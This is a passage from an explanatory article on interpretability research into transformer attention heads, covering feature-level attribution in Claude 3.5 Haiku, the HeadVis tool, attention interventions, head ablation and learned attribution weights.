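The main directions of this matrix show where the queries and keys store the property. In an artificial task where a head had to match two properties, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two keys, and all the attention moved from one position to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. The method failed to separate the properties when the head had too few dimensions to store both. Lee and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, where it shows how much of a score comes from the chosen properties and how much remains unexplained. But the researcher has to choose the properties in advance. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional features that cause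 a head to attend to a token.

### Tracing an answer through the heads

Kamath and colleagues list the pairs of internal features that contribute most to a head's score. They also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a feature at another. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

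$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\big)\,\alpha^h .$$

The attention weight $\alpha^h$ is only one factor in how much a head contributes to the connection between a source feature and a target feature. A head with a large weight contributes nothing if its value-output part doesn't turn the source feature into the target feature.

#### The name of an aunt

One prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Several heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores seem to combine two rules, one to attend to any name and one to attend especially to names of aunts and uncles.

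To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose 3% to 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally". They did this only when calculating the attention scores, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the answer depends on where these heads attend.

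When they also froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" and compensate when they aren't frozen.

#### The colour of a banana

When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, it uses two groups of attention heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and discordance heads. In the concordance heads, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score and pairing it with "red" lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. The two groups also move different information, so attention to "banana" supports "yes" in one group and "no" in the other.

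Averaging the weights across heads could hide this completely. Suppose a concordance head gives "banana" a weight of 0.8 for the true statement and 0.1 for the false one, while a discordance head reverses these weights. The average is 0.45 in both cases, although the model gives opposite answers.

Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the "yellow" information with "red" in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

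These are case studies on single prompts, and the autoencoder's errors hid parts of some calculations. The method also explains the score rather than the weight, so researchers still have to look through the scores at the other positions by hand to find out why a head ignored those positions.

### What one head does across many texts

An attention head's behaviour on one prompt can be a poor guide to its behaviour on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head over a wide range of text. It displays the head's attention weights, the feature pairs that contribute to them and the information the head moves. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

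The easiest example to understand was an induction head. Such a head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came next, but this one matched sounds instead. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break, because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A heat map would show the large weight on the line break but not the rhyme that caused it.

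Another head had three unrelated functions. It connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, connected the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one. Even after identifying these functions, Luger and colleagues could not predict the head's behaviour exactly. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the heat maps nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

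Earlier work had described the third head as one that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

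#### Attention to a word that doesn't matter

The fourth head tends to connect things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This happened because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, to the position of "a". The fourth head was responding to that information, so a heat map of its weights would highlight a word that has nothing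 to do with countries.

The mismatch explains only part of the weight. When the other African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87.

#### Obstacles to interpreting heads

Luger and colleagues give several reasons why attention is hard to interpret. Researchers don't yet know what the natural units of attention look like. A head can do several unrelated jobs, or may share one job with other heads. Describing even a head with only one job may take many feature pairs. Their study examined one pair of positions at a time, so it could not detect rules that depend on competition, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

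There is evidence from a small language model that a single task can be spread over several attention heads, though this doesn't confirm that the same happens in large models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the parameters of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, so that only a few matter for any given input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, and pairs of them combine to produce recognizable behaviour, such as detecting "it" followed by a form of "to be". In such cases, a heat map of any one head shows only part of the computation.

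In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced public access to HeadVis for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Shifting attention towards function words

If attention weights measure how much a model uses a token, raising them should change the model's behaviour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They suspected that these tokens help a model carry information across a sentence.

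They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. In every head, they added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention score of each function token:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} + \delta\,[\,j \text{ is a function token}\,]\big).$$

A $\delta$ of 2 multiplies the exponential of the score by 7.4, but the softmax then rescales all the weights. Dangal and Shakya give figures for two models. Average attention at function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The 16% and 24% increases in the paper's summary are relative to these starting values, not shares of all the attention.

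| Model | Effect of shifting attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by up to 2.8 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.5 at long ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it, but their intervention is a weak test of that conclusion. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of their results concern much longer distances. They also changed all the heads in the same way, including those that may be irrelevant to the task.

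The outcome measure is a larger problem. The table's figures are percentage points of "degradation", which the paper defines as the fall in average attention with distance. The description of this experiment doesn't include a separate measure of the models' predictions. If the outcome was also an attention statistic, the results don't test whether the models' behaviour changed.

A second experiment did measure behaviour. The models read four facts about people with invented names and then had to rank the correct name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

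| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya argue that the fall in attention doesn't predict success, and that the comparison between LLaMA and OPT runs in the opposite direction. But across LLaMA, OPT and GPT-2, the less a model's attention falls, the better it does. Three models are too few to establish a connection, especially as GPT-2 is much smaller than the other two, but these results don't count against one.

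The results within each model support the paper's conclusion better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B improved from 36% to 84% and LLaMA-3.2-1B from 35.5% to 58.5%, even though average attention fell. But increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the task easier.

Kamath and colleagues provide better evidence about whether attention affects behaviour. They changed selected heads in a specific way, and the model's answer changed as they had predicted. Attention can therefore control an answer even if average attention is a poor guide to it.

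### Removing heads

Researchers can also remove a whole head by setting its output to zero. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They compared each head's effect on accuracy with its average attention weight on the first token, which is usually an attention sink.

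Removing heads with very large weights on the first token consistently made little difference, especially in the deeper layers. Removing heads with smaller weights on it had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The pattern was less reliable in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing heads that attended strongly to the first token occasionally lowered accuracy.

Sok and colleagues then removed many heads at once, starting with those that gave the first token the most weight. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

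| Model | Pruning ratio | All heads | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 |

Although the average losses were small, some individual losses were larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A head that matters little for one test may therefore matter for another.

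#### Heads that only look active

Large weights on the first token are one sign of an inactive head, but a head can also spread its attention over many sensible-looking words and still output almost nothing if all their value vectors are short. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some methods used only attention weights, while others used the length of the value vectors or of the head's output.

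They chose the heads separately for each input, because a head can be inactive on one text and active on another. On average, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The average length of a head's output, compared with other heads in the same layer, was the best measure for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. Looking only for large weights on the first token would have missed inactive heads that made up, on average, more than 7% of all heads. Someone choosing which heads to include in a heat map should therefore check the heads' outputs as well as their weights.

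#### When other heads compensate

If removing an attention head has little effect, the model may still have used it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that when two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may have little effect, while removing both has a large one.

Heads can also compensate when others are removed or damaged. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that, in a task that involves comparing years, an earlier head became more important when pruning damaged the heads that normally produce the output. Kamath and colleagues suspected similar compensation in the "Aunt Sally" example. Removal tests therefore show which heads a model can do without, and some of those heads may have contributed to the original answer.

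### Learning how much each head should count

The learned combination of heads in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* serves to trace a generated sentence to its sources, which can be tokens, sentences or passages in the text the model read. For source $s$, the score is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the generated tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's learned coefficient.

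Suppose one attention head gives two sentences weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the heads gives scores of 0.45 and 0.55, so the second sentence ranks higher. If the heads are instead multiplied by coefficients of 2 and 0.1 and summed, the scores are 1.61 and 0.49, and the first sentence ranks much higher.

The coefficients come from experiments on the model. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers ran the model 32 times, each time hiding a random selection of source tokens (half of them, on average) and recording how likely the model still was to produce its original sentence. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that sentence. The same coefficients then work for new texts without hiding any more tokens.

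#### Tests on answers and reasoning

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions and summarized articles. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, tracing the model's final answers to its preceding reasoning. One test removed the five sources with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the original sentence became. The other removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower that likelihood most.

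In both tests, the learned combination consistently did better than gradients and the simple average. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to each example, which takes at least 32 extra runs for each one. The improvement over the simple average mattered especially for Phi-3.5-mini, where that average did quite poorly. The learned method takes less than half the time of one ordinary run, even if the weights must be recomputed.

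Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. So a head's usefulness for tracing sources seems to be a fairly stable property of the model, and the attention weights contain information about what the model uses. That information becomes reliable only after someone calibrates the weights against the measured effects of removing inputs.

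The researchers also used the scores to select passages for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two passages. When they kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again, its answers improved, and by more than when they chose passages by average attention.

#### What calibration leaves out

A head has the same coefficient in every text, even if it has several functions, like the one that handles years, long words and line breaks. The coefficient can account for the typical size of a head's output, but not for differences between the value vectors of two tokens with the same weight. As in classifiers, the weights are also the same whichever output we want to explain, so if "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model may attend to evidence for both.

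The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for interactions between tokens. Suppose that two sentences state the same fact and the model answers correctly as long as at least one of them remains. Let the outcome be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If each sentence is missing half of the time, the best-fitting additive score is 0.5 for each sentence. These scores imply that removing either sentence alone would lower the outcome by 0.5, but it would actually have no effect. Removing both would lower the outcome by 1.
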